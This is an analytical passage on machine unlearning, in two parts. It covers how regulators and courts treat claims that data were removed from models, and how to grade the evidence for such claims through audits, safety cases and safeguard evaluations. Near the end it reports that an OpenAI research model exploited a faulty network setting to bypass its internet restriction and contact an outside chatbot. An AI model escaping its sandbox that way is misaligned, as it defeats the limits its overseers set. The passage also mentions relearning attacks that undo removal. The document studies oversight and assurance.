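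Retraining without the data removes it by definition, but proving that the retraining was done takes a lot of computation, which pushes developers towards approximate methods. *Verifiable Unlearning on Edge* (2025) considers a proof of full retraining "computationally prohibitive" for users' devices and instead proves that an approximate update, which needs little computation, was run. This proof takes less computation, but the user needs separate evidence that the update works.

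Records are most useful for procedures that already have a guarantee, such as retraining or a certified algorithm that the developer can attest to running. No such procedure exists for removing capabilities from language models. A proof that a developer ran RMU, for instance, would show only that the developer used a method whose effects brief fine-tuning can largely undo.

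## How regulators and courts have treated claims of removal

European data protection authorities expect a developer to show that nobody can reasonably extract personal data from a model. The US Federal Trade Commission has instead ordered companies to destroy models built on wrongly obtained data, which makes it unnecessary to determine what the weights contain. Courts in Munich and London reached different results on whether weights can contain a copy of a song or a photograph, within a week of each other in November 2025.

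### When a model counts as anonymous

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. They can require an organization to delete their personal data if, for example, they have withdrawn their consent or the organization used the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, such as for some kinds of research. The article does not mention trained models. Machine learning researchers often assume that it covers them, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that lawyers still dispute this. The paper also says it would be extreme to delete a whole model because one of the many thousands of people in its training data asks for erasure.

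The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so much depends on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, addressed this question at the request of Ireland's regulator in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides those authorities when they investigate a particular model.

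The EDPB does not accept that a model is anonymous merely because its weights hold no readable records. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a form from which someone may be able to extract them. Some models can never qualify, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Any other model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

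1. that someone extracts personal data about her directly from the model
2. that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This depends on the time and money an attack takes, what other information the attacker may have, and what technology is available and how it is developing. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. The assessment also has to cover direct access to the model, so an output filter can help prevent extraction through the model's outputs but isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't protect against direct access.

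The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Because the condition applies to every person, an average isn't enough. Suppose a tester tries to extract data about 3,000 randomly chosen people and fails every time. By the rule of three, the attack could still work on up to 0.1% of people, or 5,000 if the training data cover five million.

The EDPB's opinion also leaves unclear how much weight membership inference carries. Its two conditions for anonymity concern extraction and queries, but it lists membership inference among the attacks to test. VaultGemma has a strong guarantee against the extraction of a secret that appears only once but a weak one against membership inference, and the opinion doesn't settle whether such a model is anonymous.

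The legal definition of personal data may change. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed simplifying the GDPR. Under the November 2025 proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, information would not be personal data for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organization does. A company that can only query a model might then hold no personal data, while the developer who has the model's weights does. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt this change, which becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree to it.

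### The evidence a developer can offer

The EDPB lists evidence of anonymity from every stage of a model's development. Authorities can look at how the developer chose the sources, whether it filtered out or disguised personal data, and whether its training methods limit memorization. The EDPB calls it crucial to check for effective privacy-preserving techniques, such as differential privacy. Code reviews and audits can show whether the developer built what it had planned. The presence or absence of any one of these items does not settle whether the model is anonymous.

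Authorities should also examine how many attacks the developer tried, how often and how well. The EDPB says that withstanding well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Audits and relearning experiments support the same conclusion.

The developer's documentation should ideally include the threat model, the ratio of training data to weights, estimates of the likelihood of re-identification, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from this that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything.

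The EDPB's opinion discusses unlearning only briefly, under legitimate interest, a legal basis that lets a developer use personal data without consent if people's own interests and rights don't outweigh the developer's. A developer can strengthen its case by letting people report that a model has memorized their data, then reproducing the problem and testing unlearning methods on it. Output filters and attempts to remove or suppress data after training can also count in the developer's favour. But the EDPB treats all of these as safeguards beyond what the law already requires, so a developer can't cite the opinion to show that a filter or an unlearning method satisfies an erasure request.

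### Destroying the model

A developer who trained a model on unlawfully processed data has a strong incentive to claim that the data are gone. If the developer can show that the model is now anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation and that the earlier violation should not affect its later use. If the model still contains personal data, an authority can impose a fine or order the deletion of the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the deletion of the entire dataset, the model, or both. It must consider whether such an order is proportionate, including whether retraining would solve the problem.

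The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models outright. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. The FTC had ordered Cambridge Analytica to do something similar in 2019, over data taken from Facebook profiles. Later settlements required the same of WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022, over children's data, and of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition.

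These orders avoid most of the difficulties with data removal. Because no modified model remains, nobody has to compare one with a reference model or choose an ε. The words "in part" also remove any need to measure how much the data influenced the weights. Everalbum had to give the FTC a statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the material. Lying in such a statement is a crime, but the statement can't prove that no copy exists. It is also arguable whether the orders cover a second network trained on the outputs of the destroyed one.

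None of these cases went to a contested trial, so they are weak evidence of how far a court would let the FTC go. They also concerned systems for particular tasks. Destroying a general language model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful would be a much harsher penalty and would probably fail the EDPB's proportionality test in many cases.

### Ireland and the United Kingdom

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) draws on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part in this supervision voluntarily, and the regulator tries to influence a product's design before its European launch. The report's observations on AI technologies include sections on transparency, the right to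 object and data minimization, but no separate section on erasure. Data minimization keeps personal data out of the training set, and an objection can do the same if it arrives early enough. An objection that arrives after training raises the same technical problem as a request for erasure.

In a consultation on generative AI, developers told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that retraining a model to erase someone's influence would be impractical or infeasible. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* records that they wanted to handle erasure in the application instead, mainly with output filters. Civil society groups replied that developing and deploying the models is unlawful if developers can't uphold people's rights.

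The ICO did not fully accept either position. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025), it warned that filters, the developers' preferred remedy, "may not be sufficient" for deletion requests because the data stay in the model. It could not name a better remedy because it also found that unlearning had not yet proved feasible in practice.

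The ICO then supervised leading developers directly. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports the results, which the regulator published in October. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI had made or promised changes, including clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO had also selected xAI for supervision, but paused this when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

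None of these commitments is a demonstrated method of deletion. In *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, Heaton (2026) reports that the ICO accepts that removing a person's details from a model already trained on them is still an open problem. The ICO also says that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it has raised this with the government, as Stan reports.

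Developers have to show safeguards that "materially reduce risk", as Poireault (2026) puts it in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. This seems easier to meet than the EDPB's condition for anonymity, because it asks for an improvement instead of a low remaining risk. If a modification cuts the success rate of extraction from 80% to 40%, the reduction is arguably material, but the remaining risk is far from insignificant. The two standards also test different things, since a model can have good safeguards and still contain personal data. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds the UK and EU expectations broadly similar, with differences in practical detail and documentation.

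### Information that a system can output

Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act from January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A company therefore can't avoid the Act, including its right to deletion, just by arguing that a model consists of numbers.

The amendment doesn't specify how to determine whether a system has this capability. If a filter blocks every ordinary request for a person's address but a rare prompt gets past it, the system can still literally output the address. If nobody knows such a prompt, it is unclear how hard an investigator has to look for one. The wording also refers to AI systems, which might include the filter, whereas the EDPB requires authorities to consider direct access to the model underneath. The same modification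 could therefore look better under California's wording than under the EDPB's.

### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025 that a language model can contain a copy of a work. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence and concluded that the model had memorized them. It held that storing the lyrics in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights represent them only as probabilities. It also held that the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, did not cover this storage, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the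 infringing outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had reached a different result for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and its copyright claim about the outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them. The main remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored the photographs. Getty received permission to appeal on this issue in December 2025.

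The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output recognizable lyrics, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs. Networks memorize only some training examples, so both findings can be correct for the works in question. Neither ruling settles for all models whether the weights contain the training data.

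The Munich court inferred from the model's outputs that its weights contained the lyrics. This inference is sound when the text is long and specific and the developer is known to have trained on it. If a modified model stops producing the lyrics, that is much weaker evidence that the weights no longer contain them. In Zhang and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, quantization revealed that a model can still contain text it no longer produces. If storage is itself an infringement, as in Munich, an output filter leaves that infringement in place.

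### Two acts with different legal effects

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that policymakers expect too much of unlearning because they equate removing information from the weights with suppressing outputs. Removal applies to specific items in a training set. A developer can leave out a particular picture of Spider-Man and retrain, but the idea of Spider-Man is spread across many pictures, comments and descriptions.

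Even successfully removing the pictures of Spider-Man doesn't guarantee anything about a model's outputs, since the model may combine what it learned elsewhere into a character that looks like him. Similarly, a developer might remove every document that a person asked it to delete, and the model might still correctly state her employer by inferring it from other people's documents, which is probably what she wanted to prevent.

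Suppression, by contrast, can stop a model from naming the employer without removing the documents' influence. It also can't control how people use the outputs it allows. A description of how a virus spreads can help a nurse or someone planning an attack, and a filter that checks only the text may be unable to distinguish the two. The paper therefore concludes that unlearning alone is unlikely ever to achieve full legal compliance, and recommends that policymakers treat it as one part of a reasonable effort.

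This argument doesn't show that every law requires both acts. The law may forbid including some material in the training data at all. The paper's example is images of child sexual abuse, for which it describes removal as possibly necessary but still not sufficient. For other material, the law may restrict only what reaches the public.

### When suppression may be enough

The best argument for accepting suppression comes from the right to be forgotten. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice required a search engine to remove certain links from the results for a person's name, even if the original page stayed online. This made the information much harder to find, and the court considered it a meaningful remedy.

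A similar argument applies to a model if the harm comes only from its outputs, the provider keeps the weights, and the suppression is effective against the system's actual users. Someone who asks a company's chatbot for a stranger's address can't fine-tune the weights or switch off the filter. If the provider reliably blocks the address, it protects the stranger from that user, whatever the weights contain. Retraining might protect the stranger less, because the new model could infer the address from other sources.

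Some regulators have moved in this direction. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, suggests that developers who keep their models closed may be able to rely more on technical controls, such as restricting access to an interface they monitor. Jameson describes the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, which draw on a later search engine case. They would allow some accidental collection of sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, under four conditions, one of which is that the developer takes measures to prevent the data's dissemination.

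The Digital Omnibus proposal goes further and would require a developer who finds such sensitive data in a model to remove the data. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to protect the data effectively from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Suppression would then be an accepted substitute for removal, but only for this kind of data.

The case for suppression is weaker if people can use the model without the filter. The provider's own staff can bypass it, and the provider may later release the weights, sell them or have them stolen. The EDPB tells authorities to consider unintended disclosure. Suppression must also be effective, and Gupta and colleagues' attacks showed that a near-perfect benchmark score doesn't prove that it is. A provider who relies on suppression should therefore claim only that its service blocks the data under tested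 conditions, and should repeat the tests when the model or the filter changes.

### Who has to prove what

The law is clearer about who must provide evidence than about how strong that evidence must be. Under the GDPR, the developer has to demonstrate compliance, and an authority needs "sufficient evidence" before it accepts that a model is anonymous. But the EDPB doesn't specify a maximum extraction rate, number of attempts or level of statistical confidence. NIST's guidance on values of ε is technical advice, not a legal limit.

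In court, the claimant usually has to prove the infringement. An English civil court asks whether an alleged fact is more likely true than not, while a German court must be convinced that it is true, though absolute certainty isn't required. These standards apply to facts such as whether a model memorized a particular song, and don't limit how much a modified model may still reveal.

The same evidence can therefore lead to different outcomes. Suppose a developer claims to have removed a novelist's letters from a model but kept poor records and ran only a few tests. Nobody has managed to extract a letter. A data protection authority could reject the claim because the developer hasn't shown that extraction is unlikely. If the novelist sued for copyright infringement, arguing that the weights still contain her letters, she could lose because she can't show that they do.

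## How to grade a claim

Most schemes for grading safety or security evidence focus more on how thoroughly someone checked a system than on whether they checked the right property. A claim of removal or prevention needs separate grades for thoroughness and relevance, because a developer can prove that a model has a property that has little to do with the harm at issue.

### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The vendor writes a security target, which lists what the product protects, the threats it protects against, and the assumptions about how people will use it. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against this document. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, rate how rigorous the check was. At EAL1 the laboratory mostly tests the product's functions. At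 EAL4 it also examines the design and part of the source code, and EAL7 requires mathematical verification of the design.

The laboratory also attacks the product. The standard rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it takes, and at higher levels the product must resist more capable attackers. Few tests of unlearning describe the attacker's resources in such detail.

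A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) doesn't make a product more secure, because the security target may contain very few requirements. Windows 2000 received EAL4 in 2002, but its target was written for well-managed, non-hostile users who might at most casually try to get around the protections. Critics objected that the rating therefore didn't show whether a computer connected to the internet was safe. They also complain that evaluations are expensive and so slow that a newer version may be on sale before the certificate arrives.

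### AI assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for such audits (Fortune, 2026).

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
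| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off | Abilities that only sophisticated methods bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
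| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Each level combines the scope of the audit with the auditor's access, independence and rigour. At AAL-1, auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest, while at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

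Like an EAL, an AAL rates the audit and not the model, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. AAL-1 has a serious gap for claims of removal, because an auditor who can only send queries can't fine-tune the weights. Fine-tuning was the most effective attack in Che and colleagues' tests of removed biology knowledge. Brundage and colleagues expect higher assurance to require the ability to modify the model.

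Deeper access is becoming available. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for a secure on-site workplace, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. Staff from three of these groups co-wrote the AAL proposal with many others, so some of its supporters also do the kind of work it calls for.

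### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

A safety case for the claim that a chatbot won't help anyone make a pathogen might divide it into smaller claims, such as that the model lacks the knowledge, that users can't restore it, and that a filter catches dangerous answers. The developer has to supply evidence for each claim and explain why the evidence supports it. A safety case therefore has to connect test results to harm, which a benchmark score doesn't do. It doesn't come with a grade, and its quality depends on who challenges it.

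In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under these guidelines, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company prepares to pause all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate it, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

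In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a required safety review at each stage. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass this review before staff can use the model outside the research environment, and again before public release. OpenAI decides whether its own evidence is sufficient, so a passed review is not an independent grade.

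Safety engineers have criticized how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that work on AI safety cases mostly begins when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing it before release is only one step. AI developers often argue instead that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that such a safety case can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what the company had already decided. They also discuss Greenblatt, a critic from within AI safety research, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

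This objection matters especially for post-hoc modifications because they are made after training. Filtering the training data has the strongest published record of resisting relearning, but a developer has to decide on it before training begins.

### The AI Security Institute's principles

The UK's AI Security Institute has published a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse, meaning measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

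1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, ideally with the adversaries it has considered and the assumptions it makes.
2. It describes the safeguards. Some block harmful behaviour, some keep certain people from using the system, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. It documents evidence that they work, such as attacks by skilled testers, and has outsiders either gather or assess some of it.
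4. It plans regular reassessments, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, writes down why, and ideally shares this justification with outsiders for criticism.

These steps make it much clearer what a claim of prevention means, but they include no levels or pass mark. The developer chooses the requirement and judges whether it has been met, so a developer could follow every step with a weak requirement, much as a Common Criteria vendor can write an undemanding security target. The principles also leave out protection against theft of the model, so meeting them doesn't justify a claim about what someone with stolen weights could recover. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later work from the AI Security Institute, gives an example of a safety case for such safeguards.

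### Confidence as a number

A regulator might prefer a single figure, such as 95% confidence that a safety claim is true. Such a figure would also show how much confidence is lost at lower levels of assurance, which Rushby (2017) argues we need some way to measure. The standard for aircraft software, for example, has 62 objectives at level C and only 26 at level D.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depended on seven components, three of them estimates of how well the evidence supports a smaller claim and four of them side conditions. If the components are independent and component i holds with probability pᵢ, then

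confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

The second formula holds even if the components depend on one another. To reach 95% overall, both formulas require about 99.3% confidence in every component. A complete safety case is much larger, and one with 70 components would require about 99.93%. In an example where the three pieces of evidence had probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, the first formula gave about 20% and the second gave zero.

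Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim could make the case for it stronger. If a removal method and a filter each had a 90% chance of preventing a harm, and they failed independently, at least one would work 99% of the time. But their failures may not be independent, because the same cleverly phrased request might defeat both.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA, found that existing techniques for quantifying confidence can give implausible results, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. According to Rushby, they tested 12 proposals by changing details in the proposers' own examples, and all 12 failed. At least one later method avoids these counterexamples, but its results still depend on someone's estimates of the individual probabilities. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*,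 which describes a software tool for assurance arguments, recommends using the numbers to find weak points and compare levels of assurance but not to make the overall decision, which seems a sensible limit.

The δ in a certificate is valid only if the code matches the proof, so a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁵ does not justify 99.999% confidence in the developer's claim. A 2% chance of a bug that invalidates the guarantee would be 2,000 times as large as that δ.

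### Two grades

The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis and not an established standard. It grades the strength of the evidence from 1 to 5.

| Strength | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | The developer's word, or a proof whose assumptions nobody has checked for this model | Whether the modification did anything |
| 2. Fixed benchmark | A score on a test that doesn't change in response to the model | Whether other questions or attacks would give a different result |
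| 3. Adaptive test by the developer | Attacks that testers revise until they work or the budget runs out | Whether the developer tried hard enough to prove itself wrong |
| 4. Independent test | Adaptive attacks by outsiders who have the weights and a stated budget | Whether a larger budget or a new attack would succeed |
| 5. Checked proof | A bound whose assumptions someone has checked on the actual model and code | Whether the check missed a mistake |

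Grade 3 ranks above grade 2 because near-perfect benchmark scores have hidden frequent leaks in some tests. Grade 4 ranks above grade 3 because the developer has an interest in a good result. An outside test without access to the weights stays at grade 3 because it leaves out the attacks that have recovered the most. A signed log or a cryptographic proof that a procedure ran doesn't raise the grade by itself, but it may be necessary to show that a proof applies to the released model. The grades apply only to evidence in favour of a claim. If someone reliably recovers what the developer says is gone, the claim is false whatever its grade.

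The other grade, fit, measures how easily the harm could still happen, assuming that everything the developer has shown is true. The fit is close if the harm would be very unlikely, partial if the evidence rules it out only for some records, inputs or adversaries, and poor if it could still happen easily. A bound too loose to be useful also has a poor fit. For example, a correct proof that ε is at most 5,000 would get a 5 for strength but have a poor fit, because it rules out almost nothing.

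Grading claims on a single scale would hide the difference between how strong the evidence is and how well it fits the threat. Suppose two developers want to keep their open models from helping people make pathogens. One proves that swapping up to five words of a forbidden request for synonyms can't turn a refusal into an answer. The other has no proof but gives an outside team the weights and a month of computing time, and the team recovers nothing useful. The proof would rank higher on a single scale, but an adversary can get around it by asking in another language or fine-tuning the model. The outside team tested the attacks that matter most for a model anyone can download. A single scale would also encourage developers to prove whatever is easiest to prove. Nobody should average the two grades either, since a strong proof could then make up for a poor fit.

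The scheme has weaknesses. Graders may disagree about fit, because it is a matter of judgement. Someone also has to specify the harm before grading starts, and it should not be the developer alone, who could choose a harm that suits the evidence. Feakins and colleagues would probably object to the numbered levels too, because they oppose turning safety arguments into rigid standards. The grades should therefore supplement a written argument.

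### Five claims

The table grades five typical claims, based on what a developer might plausibly have to support them.

| Claim | What the developer has | Strength | Fit | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We deleted your data" | A note that staff erased the record from storage | 1 | Poor, if the worry is what the model reveals | "We erased your record from our storage. We had already trained our current model on it, and we have not changed the model." |
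| "Trained with ε = 8" | A proof for DP-SGD, with code and sampling checked by outsiders | 5 | Close for extracting a random secret that appears once, poor for membership inference | "For any single sequence of 1,024 tokens, training satisfied ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Others may still be able to tell whether we used a sequence, and repeated text has less protection." |
| "The model no longer knows how to make pathogens" | A fall from 70% to 26% on a multiple-choice test | 2 | Poor for an open model, partial for a chatbot | "Our model now does little better than guessing on one biology test. We have not tested whether other prompts or fine-tuning bring the knowledge back." |
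| "Robust within radius 0.5" | Certificates from voting under noise | 5 | Close for faint changes to pixels, poor for stickers or new camera angles | "On 49% of test pictures, our classifier is right and no change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 alters its answer. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong." |
| "Unlearned with a certified method" | A proof that assumes a convex loss, applied to a deep network | 1 | Close, if the proof applied and ε were small | "We ran a removal method whose proof does not cover our network. We claim no ε and have not audited the result." |

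The first developer could raise its grades to 5 and "close" by retraining the model without the record and letting an auditor replay the training. Those grades would apply only to the record itself, not to facts that the new model could infer from other people's data.

The claim about ε = 8 shows why fit depends on the harm. If a random ten-digit account number appears in one training sequence, the chance that the model produces it on a given attempt is at most e⁸ × 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 3 million. But the same bound allows membership inference with near certainty. If nobody had checked the code, the strength would be 1 for both harms, because the developer might have shuffled its data while reporting the ε for Poisson sampling.

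No one has proved that a capability was removed from a language model, so the pathogen claim can't currently get a grade above 4. To reach 4, the developer would have to let outsiders attack the weights and report the resources they used. The developer could then honestly claim, "An independent team fine-tuned the model on up to 10,000 documents, and its accuracy stayed below 30%." This is less reassuring than "no longer knows", but other people can check it.

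The last claim's proof concerns the right harm but doesn't apply to the model, which is the opposite of the robustness claim's problem. An audit could raise the last claim's strength to 3 or 4, or show that the removal failed.

### What to disclose

Nobody can assign these grades from a press release. Besides the items that every guarantee has to state, such as the threat model and the size of the bound, a developer should disclose:

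- the exact version of the model and the number format, hardware and filters that were part of the test
- the attacker's budget, including computing time, training examples, number of attempts and the testers' expertise
- every test it ran, including the unfavourable ones, and whether it chose them before seeing any results
- how it obtained each constant in a proof, since an estimate from a few samples is not an upper limit
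- the model's accuracy before and after the modification, because a ruined model can pass almost any removal test
- who did the testing, who paid for it, and whether the developer could block publication.

Some of this is too sensitive to publish, because an attack that restores knowledge of pathogens is dangerous and the people named in a forget set have a right to privacy. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to company boards and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. The public version can still include the grades, the budget and the outcome.

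### When a grade lapses

A grade applies to one version of a model in one setting. Which changes invalidate it depends on the kind of evidence.

| Event | (ε, δ) bound on the weights | Robustness certificate | Test for removed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Holds, unless the new data contain the protected records | Lapses | Lapses |
| Quantization | Holds | Lapses | Lapses |
| A new kind of attack | Holds | Holds within the radius | Lapses until someone has tried the attack |
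| Further deletion requests | Weakens as the group grows | Holds if the weights stay the same | Holds if the weights stay the same |
| A bug in the code behind the guarantee or test | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |

The (ε, δ) bound is the most durable guarantee because it still holds after later computation on the weights. Tests for removed knowledge are the most fragile, since rounding the weights can be enough to bring the knowledge back. A developer who releases a model in several formats therefore has to test each one.

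Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and lapses automatically when one of them no longer holds. They concede that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. For removal claims, a simple rule would be to treat every change to the weights as material until repeating the original test shows otherwise. A company that updates its model every week would then have to automate the tests.

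An assumption can also fail without any planned change. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot, although its environment was supposed to restrict internet access. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took 2.5 hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Any safety argument that relied on the internet restriction would have lapsed when the model bypassed it. A developer should decide in advance how to respond to such a failure, because it will be under pressure to carry on.

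### The effect on disclosure

Strict grading could discourage disclosure. A developer who publishes a careful test with a mediocre result gets a mediocre grade and perhaps bad headlines, while a competitor who publishes nothing avoids both. Companies might then stop testing, or test only in private.

One way to encourage developers to publish evidence is to give unsupported claims the lowest grade. The scheme above gives them a 1, so publishing even a benchmark score raises a developer's grade. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. They would also let companies correct factual errors and fix problems before the results are published, which makes an audit less risky for companies.

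A small company can't easily pay $1 million for an audit, so the cost of testing could limit high grades to large developers. Regulators can reduce this effect by requiring strong evidence only where the potential harm is serious. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs doesn't need the same evidence as an open model that might help someone make a pathogen. Public institutes could also test models whose developers can't afford an audit.

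Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can still run ten tests and publish the best three. Announcing the tests in advance would help, but only a legal duty can make an unwilling company disclose anything. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, Fortune reports. OpenAI has backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. If the law requires disclosure, companies can no longer respond to strict grading by withholding their results, though they may still be tempted to choose easy tests. Regulators would therefore have to require publication and also specify the harm to test for and the minimum budget for the attack.
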